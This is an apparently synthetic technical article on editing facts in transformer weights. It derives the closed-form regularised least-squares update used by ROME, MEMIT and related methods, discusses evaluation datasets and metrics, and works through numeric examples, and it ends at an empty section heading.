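# Editing facts in transformer weights by regularised least squares: the closed-form update and the role of the norm penalty

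## A factual edit as a change to one linear layer

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model is trained to predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and it learns many facts in the process. For example, it will normally continue "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Some of what it learns is wrong, and some goes out of date. Retraining a large model to fix a handful of facts is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to write corrections directly into the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

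In one line of this work, researchers choose a matrix inside the model, find the input vector it receives when the model reads the fact's subject, and find an output vector that would lead the model to the new answer. They then solve a least-squares problem for a change to the matrix that makes it map the input vector to the output vector. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which calculates the change for a single fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extended the calculation to batches and inserted 10,000 facts at once, spreading the change over several layers. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many later methods are variants of the same least-squares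 problem.

### The residual stream and the feed-forward block

A transformer, the architecture in which these methods work, is a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a vector of numbers, 1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that features in many editing experiments. Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it:

h(after) = h(before) + a + m

Here a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

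The feed-forward block consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function f between them. Leaving out a normalising step, and writing x for the block's input:

k = f(U x), then m = W k

The first matrix, U, widens the vector, typically fourfold, so k has 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL. The second matrix, W, reduces it back to 1,600. The edit changes W, which is called W0 before any edit. There is no nonlinearity between W and the residual stream, so it is easy to calculate how a change to W affects the block's output.

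### Why a matrix can serve as a memory

Storing pairs of vectors in a matrix is a much older idea than the transformer. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored each pair, a key q and a datum x, by adding the product x q^T to one shared matrix. Multiplying that matrix by a key gives back its datum, plus every other datum scaled by the overlap between its key and the one in use. This unwanted part, which Kohonen called crosstalk, vanishes only when the keys are orthogonal. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, reached the same rule from neuroscience. If each connection between two groups of neurons changes in proportion to the activity on both of its sides, presenting the first pattern brings back the second plus a calculable amount of noise.

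A year later, in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) chose the matrix by least squares instead of adding up products. Recall is then exact as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more keys than entries in each key, at least one key must be a weighted sum of the others, and the matrix generally gives only the best approximation.

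ROME and MEMIT apply this picture to W. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues assume that pretraining left W0 at the least-squares optimum for some unknown set of keys and values. Nobody has shown this, but the method doesn't really depend on it. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) write the same objective as a penalty on changes to the matrix's current outputs, whatever those are.

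The word "key" has two meanings in this literature. In ROME and the methods based on it, the key is the whole 6,400-entry vector k that enters W. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) instead treats each of the block's hidden neurons as a separate memory. The neuron's incoming weights are the key, which matches a pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights are the value. This meaning is still used, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Both meanings are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.

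The choice of layer and token is based on an experiment by Meng and colleagues. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, added noise to the subject's tokens, and then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones recovered the correct answer. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs over a run of layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The usual edit therefore changes a middle feed-forward block at the subject's last token, though this rule of thumb has exceptions, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where the decisive token was "Mitsubishi".

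### One edit, from prompt to residual

Meng and colleagues illustrate MEMIT with an edit that makes the model complete the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". The fact has a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport) and an object, which the edit changes from basketball to baseball.

To get the key k, researchers run the model on text that ends in the subject's name and record the vector entering W at the last token of "Jordan". This vector depends somewhat on the preceding text, so they put short random passages before the name and average the resulting vectors. In the ROME experiments, leaving out the passages modestly lowered the overall editing score, from 89.2 to 86.1.

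The target value v is the output W should give for this key. Gradient descent finds v by treating the block's output at that token as a free vector and adjusting it until the model assigns a high probability to "baseball", while all the model's weights stay fixed. ROME adds a second term to the objective that keeps the model's continuation of "Michael Jordan is a" close to the original, so that changing his sport does not also change what the model says he is. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that locate-then-edit methods of this kind tend to overfit the edited facts.

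The residual is the part of the target that the matrix does not yet deliver:

r = v - W k

An edit adds a weight change D to W, and it succeeds if and only if D maps the key k to the residual r, so that D k = r. For a batch of edits, the keys are the columns of a matrix K1, the target values are the columns of V1, and the residuals are the columns of R = V1 - W K1. The aim is then to make D K1 close to R.

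The condition D k = r leaves D almost entirely undetermined. In GPT-2 XL, W and D each have about 10.2 million entries, and one edit supplies only 1,600 equations. Suppose instead that keys and outputs have two entries each, with k = (2, 0) and r = (0, 1). Then the condition fixes the first column of D at (0, 1/2) and leaves the second free. Any second column makes the edit equally well, but the choice determines how the edit changes the output for keys with a nonzero second entry.

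### Two wishes that conflict

The layer should map the edited key to its new output and every other key to its old one. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli call these aims memorisation and preservation.

Squared error takes the difference between the actual and desired outputs, squares each entry and adds up the squares, so one large error adds more to the total than several small ones of the same combined size. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With this norm, ||D K1 - R||^2 is the total squared error over a batch of edits, and ||D||^2 measures the size of the weight change.

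In the miniature case, let (1, 1) be the key of a fact that should not change. Setting the second column of D to zero gives the smallest possible change, with a squared norm of 1/4, but it shifts the output for (1, 1) by (0, 1/2). This shift is Kohonen's crosstalk, and it occurs because the key overlaps with the edited one. Setting the second column to (0, -1/2) keeps the output for (1, 1) the same, but it doubles the squared norm and changes the output for (0, 1), which the smaller change does not affect.

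The difficulty remains in higher dimensions. Once the keys to be preserved span all 6,400 directions, as they do in practice, any nonzero D changes the output for at least one of them. An editing method can only control how large the disturbance is and how it is distributed among the keys. ROME fixes the new output exactly and minimises the disturbance subject to that constraint. MEMIT minimises a weighted sum of the squared error on the new output and the squared disturbance to the preserved outputs, so its edit may stop short of the full residual.

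There is no list of the keys that a model needs to preserve, so Meng and colleagues used a sample as a stand-in (K0). They collected 100,000 keys by running the model over Wikipedia articles and sampling from all tokens, not only names. The calculation needs only the sample's second-moment matrix C, the average of k k^T, which measures how heavily ordinary text uses each input direction.

### Datasets and measures

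Most editing papers report results on two datasets. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records. Each contains a false fact to be written into the model, such as moving the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The unedited model usually gives this fact a low probability. A record also contains two paraphrases of the prompt, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true (the Turkish Red Crescent, for example), and openings for the model to continue as free text. The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with true answers. One record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58 was commissioned, a rephrasing of it, and an unrelated question.

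| Measure | Example after the baseball edit | Success on CounterFact | Success on zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | New answer more probable than the old | New answer is the model's top answer |
| Generalisation | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" | Same test on paraphrases | Same test on a paraphrase |
| Specificity, or locality | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | Old answer more probable than the new | Top answer to an unrelated question is correct |

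The overall score in many papers is the harmonic mean of these three percentages, which a single poor result pulls down sharply.

Specificity on zsRE is a weak test because an edit mostly damages predictions about similar subjects, and zsRE measures specificity on random ones. In the ROME experiments on GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the zsRE score only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but it lowered the score on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects from 78.1% to 40.4%.

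Fluency is a check on the edited model's text, usually measured as the entropy of its two- and three-word sequences. This entropy falls when the model repeats itself ("baseball baseball baseball"). Fluency detects failures that the other measures miss. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 99.4% but fluency fell from 622 to 294. MEMIT kept fluency at 620 on the same edits, with 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalisation and 73.7% specificity.

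Researchers test abilities unrelated to the edited facts, which none of this covers, by running general benchmarks before and after editing. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, for example, used four language-understanding tasks from the GLUE collection, including sentiment analysis and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

### Why scores from different papers do not compare

The two success tests in the table can give different results for the same edit. Suppose the edited model gives golf a probability of 30%, baseball 20% and basketball 15%. The edit passes the CounterFact test because baseball is more probable than basketball, but it fails the zsRE test because golf is the top answer. *AlphaEdit* (2024), a later relative of MEMIT, and *MetaKE* (2026) both use the more lenient pairwise test for CounterFact. Results seem to be stable when the same test is used. *Reproducibility Study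 of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) applied 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 and got an efficacy of 99.25%, compared with a published 98.90%.

*HoReN* (2026) uses a third convention, the share of answer tokens that the model generates correctly. Under this measure, a model that answers "Illinois Institute of Technology" when the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" can still get most of the credit.

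Measured success also depends on how the model produces its answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, showed that many evaluations feed the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer (teacher forcing) and cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. They instead let the model write freely and had another language model judge the result. Average success, around 96% under the usual tests, fell to 38.5% for six methods on questions that Llama 2 had previously got wrong. That average somewhat understates the least-squares methods, because it includes two methods that store edits in added parameters and scored only 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. These scores are still far below those in the original papers, and each edit was applied alone to a fresh copy of the model.

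Specificity scores require the most caution, since the penalties in the least-squares problem exist largely to protect specificity. Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions and found that unedited Llama 3 8B's answers agreed with the dataset's on only about 33% of them. Even within that third, the model's response matched the expected wording just 0.5% of the time. On the questions where the answers disagreed, the model still scored 37.6% by token share under teacher forcing, presumably because the first words of an answer often make the rest predictable. CounterFact's rule, by contrast, is too lenient, since an edit can change the model's answers about Kobe Bryant a good deal and still pass, provided that baseball does not become more likely than basketball. Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of the preservation penalty and found that the standard specificity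 scores were only weakly related to it. Two methods with equal specificity scores may therefore have done quite different amounts of damage. Liu and colleagues' alternative uses no reference answers and compares the model's output probabilities on unrelated questions before and after the edit.

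## Deriving the update

The edits alone leave most of the weight change D undetermined, and penalties settle the rest. With an output penalty of strength lp and a norm penalty of strength ln, the best D has a closed form, so a fixed series of matrix operations produces it without any iterative training:

D = R K1^T (K1 K1^T + lp C + ln I)^-1

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues derived this version for ENCORE, the norm-penalised method they introduced in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. The derivation takes about half a page and mostly consists of minimising a quadratic.

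### The objective, term by term

The quantity to minimise is

J(D) = ||D K1 - R||^2 + lp tr(D C D^T) + ln ||D||^2

The first term is the squared error on the edits.

The second term measures how much the layer's outputs change for the preserved keys. For any key k the output changes by D k, and the squared length of that vector is the damage to one key. The trace, written tr, is the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries, and the squared length of a vector x equals tr(x x^T). Therefore

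||D k||^2 = tr(D k k^T D^T)

Averaging over the sample of preserved keys replaces k k^T with the second-moment matrix C and changes nothing else in the expression, so an editing method can discard the individual keys once it has computed C.

The third term is ln times the sum of the squared entries of D, which equals ln tr(D I D^T). This has the same form as the second term, with I in place of C, so the two penalties combine into tr(D M D^T), where M = lp C + ln I is the penalty matrix.

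*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same three terms. It extends the ordinary single-block case to models in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks.

### Expanding and minimising

Multiplying out the squared error gives

||D K1 - R||^2 = tr(D K1 K1^T D^T) - 2 tr(R K1^T D^T) + tr(R R^T)

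The factor of 2 appears because the two cross terms are transposes of each other and a matrix has the same trace as its transpose. Adding the penalties and collecting everything quadratic in D leaves

J(D) = tr(D A D^T) - 2 tr(R K1^T D^T) + tr(R R^T), with A = K1 K1^T + lp C + ln I

This is the matrix version of a x^2 - 2 g x + c, which has its minimum at x = g/a. Here A replaces a, and R K1^T replaces g.

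The gradient of J is a matrix of the same shape as D, and each of its entries is the derivative of J with respect to the corresponding entry of D. Two rules are enough to find it. The expression tr(B D^T) is the sum of the products of matching entries of B and D, so its gradient is B. The gradient of tr(D A D^T) is 2 D A, provided that A is symmetric. It is, because K1 K1^T, C and I all equal their own transposes. Setting the total to zero gives

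2 D A - 2 R K1^T = 0, so D A = R K1^T

This is the normal equation of the problem. Multiplying both sides on the right by the inverse of A gives the formula for D.

For a batch of 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, the matrices have these sizes:

| Matrix | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | One key per column | 6,400 × 100 |
| R | One residual per column | 1,600 × 100 |
| R K1^T | Sum of r k^T over the edits | 1,600 × 6,400 |
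| K1 K1^T, C, M and A | How heavily keys use each pair of input entries, plus the norm penalty in M and A | 6,400 × 6,400 |
| D | The weight change | 1,600 × 6,400 |

The factor R K1^T is Kohonen's rule applied to residuals, and used alone it would produce crosstalk. Multiplying by the inverse of A corrects for the overlap among the edited keys. It also shrinks the change along input directions that the penalties weight heavily, and these directions differ between the two penalties.

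Each row of D can be solved for separately, since row i of the normal equation involves only row i of R. An edit to GPT-2 XL is therefore 1,600 separate regressions, one per output entry, that share the same matrix A. When the norm penalty is the only penalty, each of these is a ridge regression.

The penalty matrix must be symmetric, but these steps don't otherwise depend on where it came from. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, split the second-moment matrix into a part covering the most heavily used directions and a remainder, and give each part its own strength. They then expand the trace and differentiate, which gives the same formula with a different M.

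### Why the norm penalty guarantees a single answer

A zero gradient shows only that J is flat at D. To compare D with the alternatives, add an arbitrary matrix E to it. The terms linear in E cancel because D satisfies the normal equation, and what remains is

J(D + E) = J(D) + ||E K1||^2 + lp tr(E C E^T) + ln ||E||^2

None of the three added terms can be negative. If ln is above zero, the last one is positive for every nonzero E. Any other weight change therefore gives an objective at least ln ||E||^2 higher than D does, so D is the only minimiser.

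The same reasoning shows that the inverse exists. For any nonzero vector x,

x^T A x = ||K1^T x||^2 + lp x^T C x + ln ||x||^2

and this is at least ln ||x||^2. A matrix that sends some nonzero x to zero would make the left side zero, so A cannot be such a matrix and must be invertible. In the language of eigenvalues, which are the factors by which a symmetric matrix stretches its principal directions, every eigenvalue of A is at least ln. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026), which applies ridge regression to a different problem, relies on the same guarantee.

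*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the whole objective as one ordinary least-squares problem by stacking the edits, the preserved keys and a scaled identity matrix. The identity matrix represents the norm penalty as a set of additional preserved keys, one for each entry of the input vector. Each key has a single nonzero entry, and its target is the output W0 already gives for it. These artificial keys span the entire input space, so the regression always has enough data, however few real keys the sample contains.

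### What can fail without it

When ln is zero, whether the solution is unique depends on the keys. If some input direction x is perpendicular to every edited key and every preserved key in the sample, adding any matrix of the form u x^T to D changes neither the error nor the output penalty. Infinitely many weight changes then attain the minimum, A has no inverse, and the formula is undefined. Any positive ln makes the solution unique, and as ln shrinks towards zero, that solution approaches the minimising change with the smallest norm.

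The model may use directions that are absent from the sample, so two changes that tie on the objective can still behave differently on text outside the sample.

*Moir* (2026) describes a related failure on the output side, for edits that must succeed exactly under a penalty that weights output directions differently. If some directions have zero weight, a change confined to them that preserves the edited keys' outputs does not affect the penalty, so the minimum is again not unique.

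With the output penalty alone, the objective is strictly convex, and so guaranteed to have a single minimum, only if the edited and preserved keys together span the whole input space. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for editing long passages, uses this penalty alone and calls its objective strictly convex without stating the condition. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the condition as an assumption that the second-moment matrix has no eigenvalue below some positive constant.

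In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated how many keys are needed to make A invertible in MEMIT, which has no norm penalty. Each key k adds one product k k^T to A, and the sum is invertible only if it includes as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries. A single edit to GPT-2 XL therefore needs at least 6,399 independent preserved keys in addition to its own. MEMIT's usual precomputation uses far more, about 44 million keys per layer, and takes 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J and about 40 for Llama 2 7B.

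Gupta and colleagues then tried much smaller samples. At the minimum size, editing performance fell, and some of the matrices for Llama 2 7B had no inverse because the sampled keys were not linearly independent. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, twice the minimum matched the full precomputation almost exactly. On Llama 2 7B, the matrix still had no inverse with small samples and batches of fewer than ten edits, which they fixed by adding a small regularisation term to the closed form. They recommend ten times the minimum as a general rule, which is less than 0.4% of the usual sample.

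Even when the inverse exists, computing it can be sensitive to rounding errors. In the geometry-aware paper, Liu and colleagues computed the singular values of the key matrix for one layer each of Llama 3 8B and GPT-J. These values measure how heavily the sampled keys use each direction. The largest 1% made up more than 23% of the total, and the average was close to zero. Inverting A divides by its eigenvalues, so it amplifies rounding errors in directions that the keys barely use. The norm penalty limits this by keeping every divisor at or above ln.

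Singular values are rarely exactly zero in real samples, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.01 as an example and treats any direction with a smaller singular value as unused. A norm penalty doesn't divide directions sharply in this way, because it adds the same amount in every direction.

### MEMIT's derivation and its assumption

MEMIT's published formula is the special case with ln = 0, but Meng and colleagues reached it by another route. If pretraining left W0 optimal for some stored keys K0 and values V0, as they assumed, then W0 satisfies the normal equation of that earlier problem:

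W0 K0 K0^T = V0 K0^T

Next they looked for a new matrix W0 + D that fits the stored pairs and the edits together. Its normal equation is

(W0 + D)(K0 K0^T + K1 K1^T) = V0 K0^T + V1 K1^T

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V0, and this is the point of the assumption. Nobody knows which values a model stored in pretraining, so a formula that contained V0 would be useless. The remainder is

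D (K0 K0^T + K1 K1^T) = V1 K1^T - W0 K1 K1^T = R K1^T

The unknown keys now appear only in K0 K0^T. Meng and colleagues replaced this product with a multiple of the keys' second-moment matrix, estimated from sampled text, and gave 15,000 as a typical value for the multiplier.

Suppose that the assumption is false and W0 is not optimal for the stored pairs. The subtraction then leaves an extra term on the right-hand side:

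D (K0 K0^T + K1 K1^T) = R K1^T + (V0 - W0 K0) K0^T

The extra term is the part of pretraining's error that a better matrix could have removed. If it were present, the equation would give a nonzero D even with no edits to make. That D would improve the model's fit to its training data, which may be desirable but is separate from editing facts.

In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by taking W0 K0 as the preserved targets. The extra term is then zero whatever happened in pretraining, because V0 - W0 K0 becomes W0 K0 - W0 K0. The derivation for ENCORE uses the same definition and extends it to the norm penalty. Writing W for the edited matrix, its normal equation is

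lp W C + W K1 K1^T + ln W = lp W0 C + V1 K1^T + ln W0

Substituting W = W0 + D makes both penalties' W0 terms cancel, and the formula for D follows.

The two derivations give the same update but differ in what they justify. In Meng and colleagues' derivation, the output penalty protects facts that the matrix stored optimally. In the second, it protects the layer's present behaviour, including its mistakes, and it applies equally to a matrix that earlier edits have changed.

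Meng and colleagues had to assume that the stored keys resemble a random sample of inputs. If the aim is only to preserve the model's present behaviour, the sample no longer has to match anything that happened in training. However, the sample still determines which behaviour the penalty protects, and keys from Wikipedia may represent computer code or conversation poorly.

### Reading other papers' formulas

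Published versions of the objective differ in ways that change the meaning of a given strength. Some papers sum over preserved keys where others average, and Wang and colleagues square their strengths and write keys as rows, which transposes every formula. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues also put a coefficient on the editing error. Dividing the objective through by that coefficient changes nothing about the solution, so only the ratio matters. With N for the number of preserved keys, the formulas convert as follows:

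| Source | Penalties as printed | lp | ln |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, MEMIT | λ times the average of k k^T | λ | 0 |
| Tian and colleagues, AnyEdit++ | λ Tr(ΔW C ΔW^T) | λ | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, sequential editing | λ1 on the edits, λ2 on a sum over preserved keys | N λ2 / λ1 | 0 |
| Gupta and colleagues, ENCORE | λp K0 K0^T + λn I | N λp | λn |
| Maksimov and colleagues, single-block case | 1 on a sum over preserved keys, λ on the squared weight change | N | λ |
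| Wang and colleagues, RLSEdit | μ^2 on a sum over preserved keys, λ^2 on the squared weight change | N μ^2 | λ^2 |

A strength of 15,000 applied to a sum over 44 million preserved keys is 44 million times as strong as the same value applied to the average. The table converts the formulas as printed, but a paper's code may normalise differently.

### The same change from a smaller system

The formula requires the inverse of a matrix with as many rows and columns as a key has entries: 6,400 for GPT-2 XL, 14,336 for Llama 3 8B and 16,384 for GPT-J. A batch often contains far fewer edits than that. In such cases an equivalent form is useful:

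D = R (I + K1^T M^-1 K1)^-1 K1^T M^-1

The identity matrix here has one row per edit. To see that the two forms agree, multiply out both sides of

K1^T M^-1 (M + K1 K1^T) = (I + K1^T M^-1 K1) K1^T

Each side equals K1^T + K1^T M^-1 K1 K1^T. Multiplying on the left by the inverse of I + K1^T M^-1 K1, and on the right by the inverse of M + K1 K1^T, gives

(I + K1^T M^-1 K1)^-1 K1^T M^-1 = K1^T (K1 K1^T + M)^-1

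and multiplying by R on the left turns this into the two expressions for D. Mathematicians call this step a push-through identity, and it is a consequence of the Woodbury identity for inverses.

The matrix K1^T M^-1 K1 contains the inner products between the edited keys, weighted by M^-1, with one row and one column per edit. Because of this weighting, directions in which changes are penalised more heavily contribute less. If the matrix is diagonal, the edits do not interfere with one another and each can be solved separately. Otherwise, the inverse adjusts them jointly.

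For a single edit the table shrinks to one number, and the formula becomes

D = r k^T M^-1 / (1 + k^T M^-1 k)

This shows how close MEMIT is to ROME. For ROME, which requires the new output exactly, Gupta and colleagues give

D = r k^T C0^-1 / (k^T C0^-1 k), where C0 = K0 K0^T

Apart from the choice of penalty matrix, the only difference is the 1 in the denominator, which is why the penalised edit corrects only part of the residual.

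The 1 also has a numerical benefit. Gupta and colleagues extended ROME to batches under the name EMMET, whose formula uses the overlap table K1^T C0^-1 K1 without an added identity matrix. They found that this table was often close to singular, so they stabilised it by adding 0.1 I. This gives exactly the penalised solution with M = 0.1 C0, so the stabilised EMMET is a version of MEMIT with a weak output penalty and no longer enforces its edits exactly.

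Whether the small form saves work depends on M. Let d be the length of a key and b the number of edits. The large form requires factorising a d × d matrix for every batch, and the work grows as d^3. The small form requires solving only a b × b system, but it also uses M^-1 K1. Computing that from scratch means factorising M, which is also d × d, so the small form saves no significant work for one isolated batch.

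M does not depend on the edits, so a researcher can factorise it once and apply it to every later batch in about d^2 b operations. For a recursive method that carries its inverse from one batch to the next, Wang and colleagues count a total of roughly d^2 b + d b^2 + b^3 operations per batch, plus d times b times the output length. For 100 edits to Llama 3 8B, this comes to about 26 billion operations, ignoring constant factors, against about 3 trillion for d^3 alone, which is roughly a hundredfold reduction in the linear algebra. The comparison leaves out the time spent finding the target values by gradient descent, which is also part of total editing time.

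The advantage disappears as batches grow. With 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the rewritten system has 10,000 rows and the original has 6,400, so the original takes less computation to solve.

If the norm penalty is the only penalty, M^-1 is I divided by ln and M needs no factorising. Maksimov and colleagues use this for mixture-of-experts models, where the large matrix would have a row for every key entry of every block and would be impractical to invert. Their objective also includes an output penalty, but their printed solution omits it, and the simple inverse depends on that omission. To handle an output penalty, Lyu and colleagues first restrict D to directions that the preserved keys hardly use, then apply a norm penalty within those directions, which again reduces the work to a system with one row per edit.

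The small form requires M itself to be invertible, whereas the large form requires only that M + K1 K1^T be invertible. Suppose that ln is zero, lp is 1, and C = diag(9, 0), the matrix with 9 and 0 on its diagonal, so the sampled keys never use the second input entry. An edited key of (1, 1) does use that entry, which makes M + K1 K1^T invertible. With a residual of 2, the large form gives D = (0, 2), so the whole edit acts through the second entry. The small form cannot be computed, because M = diag(9, 0) has no inverse. Any norm penalty above zero makes M invertible, and the two forms then give the same update.

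### A worked example

Suppose the matrix W0 = [2, 1] maps two inputs to one output, and the key is k = (1, 1). The current output is 2 + 1 = 3, so a target of 5 gives a residual of r = 2. Let C = diag(9, 1), which means that the first input entry has nine times the mean square of the second in ordinary text. With lp = ln = 1, the penalty matrix is M = diag(9, 1) + diag(1, 1) = diag(10, 2).

For the large form, k k^T is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones. Adding M gives A, whose determinant is 11 × 3 - 1 × 1 = 32:

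A = [11, 1; 1, 3], and A^-1 = (1/32) [3, -1; -1, 11]

where the semicolons separate rows. The product r k^T is (2, 2), so

D = (2, 2) A^-1 = (1/32) (6 - 2, -2 + 22) = (0.125, 0.625)

The small form needs no determinant. Dividing the key by the diagonal of M gives k^T M^-1 = (0.1, 0.5), and its overlap with the key is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Therefore

D = 2 × (0.1, 0.5) / (1 + 0.6) = 1.25 × (0.1, 0.5) = (0.125, 0.625)

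The edited matrix is W0 + D = [2.125, 1.625], and its output for the key is 3.75. The edit has moved the output by 0.75 of the 2 requested.

Evaluating the objective confirms that stopping there is optimal. The squared error is (0.75 - 2)^2 = 1.5625, the output penalty is 9 × 0.125^2 + 0.625^2 = 0.53125, and the norm penalty is 0.125^2 + 0.625^2 = 0.40625, for a total of 2.5. Leaving the matrix unchanged gives a total of 4, all from squared error. Among changes that reach the target exactly, (1/3, 5/3) has the smallest total penalty, about 6.67, so at these penalty strengths a complete edit is worse than no edit.

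## How penalty strength scales an edit

In the worked example, the penalised update moved the output by 0.75 instead of the requested 2, so the attained fraction, the share of the residual covered by the update, was 37.5%. For a single edit, this fraction depends on one number computed from the key and the penalty matrix.

### What one edit attains

With one key k and one residual r, the small form of the update is

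D = r (M^-1 k)^T / (1 + s), where s = k^T M^-1 k

Multiplying both sides by k gives the change in the output:

D k = r s / (1 + s)

The attained fraction is therefore s / (1 + s). It does not depend on the residual, so every entry of the output moves the same fraction of the way to its target value, and the output as a whole moves in a straight line towards the target. In the worked example s is 0.6, so the edit covers 0.6 / 1.6 = 37.5% of the distance.

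The number s also has a meaning as a price. Among all changes that deliver the whole residual, the cheapest has a penalty of ||r||^2 / s. Delivering only a fraction a of the residual costs a^2 times as much and leaves a squared error of (1 - a)^2 ||r||^2. The total is

||r||^2 ((1 - a)^2 + a^2 / s)

and its minimum is at a = s / (1 + s), the same fraction as before. A complete edit is worse than none whenever s is below 1, as it is in the worked example.

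### Scale and direction

Suppose that a researcher multiplies both penalty strengths by the same factor c. The penalty matrix becomes c M, which divides both M^-1 k and s by c. Keeping M and s for the original values,

D = r (M^-1 k)^T / (c + s), with attained fraction s / (c + s)

The factor c appears only in the denominator, so it changes the size of D and leaves its direction alone. The direction comes from M^-1 k, and for a given key and second-moment matrix it depends only on the ratio of lp to ln. For the worked example, where the old output is 3 and the target is 5:

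| Scale c | Weight change D | Output for the key | Attained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.328, 1.639) | 4.97 | 98.4% |
| 0.1 | (0.286, 1.429) | 4.71 | 85.7% |
| 1 | (0.125, 0.625) | 3.75 | 37.5% |
| 10 | (0.019, 0.094) | 3.11 | 5.7% |

In every row, the second entry of D is five times the first. It would be nine times the first with the output penalty alone, and equal to the first with the norm penalty alone.

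Changing one strength at a time alters both the size and the direction of the edit. If ln rises from 1 to 10 while lp stays at 1, M becomes diag(19, 11). The attained fraction falls to 12.6%, and the second entry of D is now only 1.7 times the first. An experiment that varies only the norm penalty therefore cannot show by itself whether a result came from the change in the edit's size or the change in its direction. A fair comparison would also adjust the common scale to keep the attained fraction constant.

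The attained fraction changes slowly with the scale of c. It is one half when c equals s, and raising it from 10% to 90% requires dividing c by 81. This is a good reason to search for a penalty strength by multiplying or dividing c rather than changing it in small steps.

### Spill-over onto other keys

The same weight change acts on every key that reaches the layer. For another key q, the output moves by

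D q = r (k^T M^-1 q) / (1 + s)

It helps to split this into two factors:

D q = r × s / (1 + s) × (k^T M^-1 q) / (k^T M^-1 k)

The first factor is the attained fraction, and the second is the spill-over per unit of edit delivered. The common scale cancels from the second factor, so strengthening both penalties together shrinks the edit and its side effects in the same proportion. Only changing the penalty ratio or the sample of preserved keys can reduce the spill-over per unit of edit. A smaller edit may still get a better specificity score, because a neighbouring fact fails the test only when its output moves far enough to change the answer.

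In the worked example, the key (1, 0) receives a sixth of the change at the edited key, and (0, 1) receives five sixths. The key (5, -1) receives none, since 5 × 0.1 - 1 × 0.5 = 0. It is orthogonal to the edited key under the inner product weighted by M^-1, though not under the ordinary one.

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the second factor in real models. They derived it for exact edits, with C in place of M, but the scale cancels, so the same number applies to MEMIT. They computed it for every pair of keys from 128 CounterFact subjects in each of 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones, and every layer of every model had some overlap. Within a model family, values tended to cluster more tightly around zero in larger models.

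Some pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of four models, the factor for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. According to Hu and colleagues, editing that layer to change one man's native language to French also changes the other's. The factor for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 was also 1.00 in GPT-J.

Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related pieces of knowledge, but tokenisation may be a simpler explanation. GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, so the first block's key depends only on the current token. Two names that end in the same token therefore have the same key there. Edits are usually made in later layers, where attention has already added information from the rest of the name. Hu and colleagues also found overlap in those layers, but between different pairs.

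### Editability

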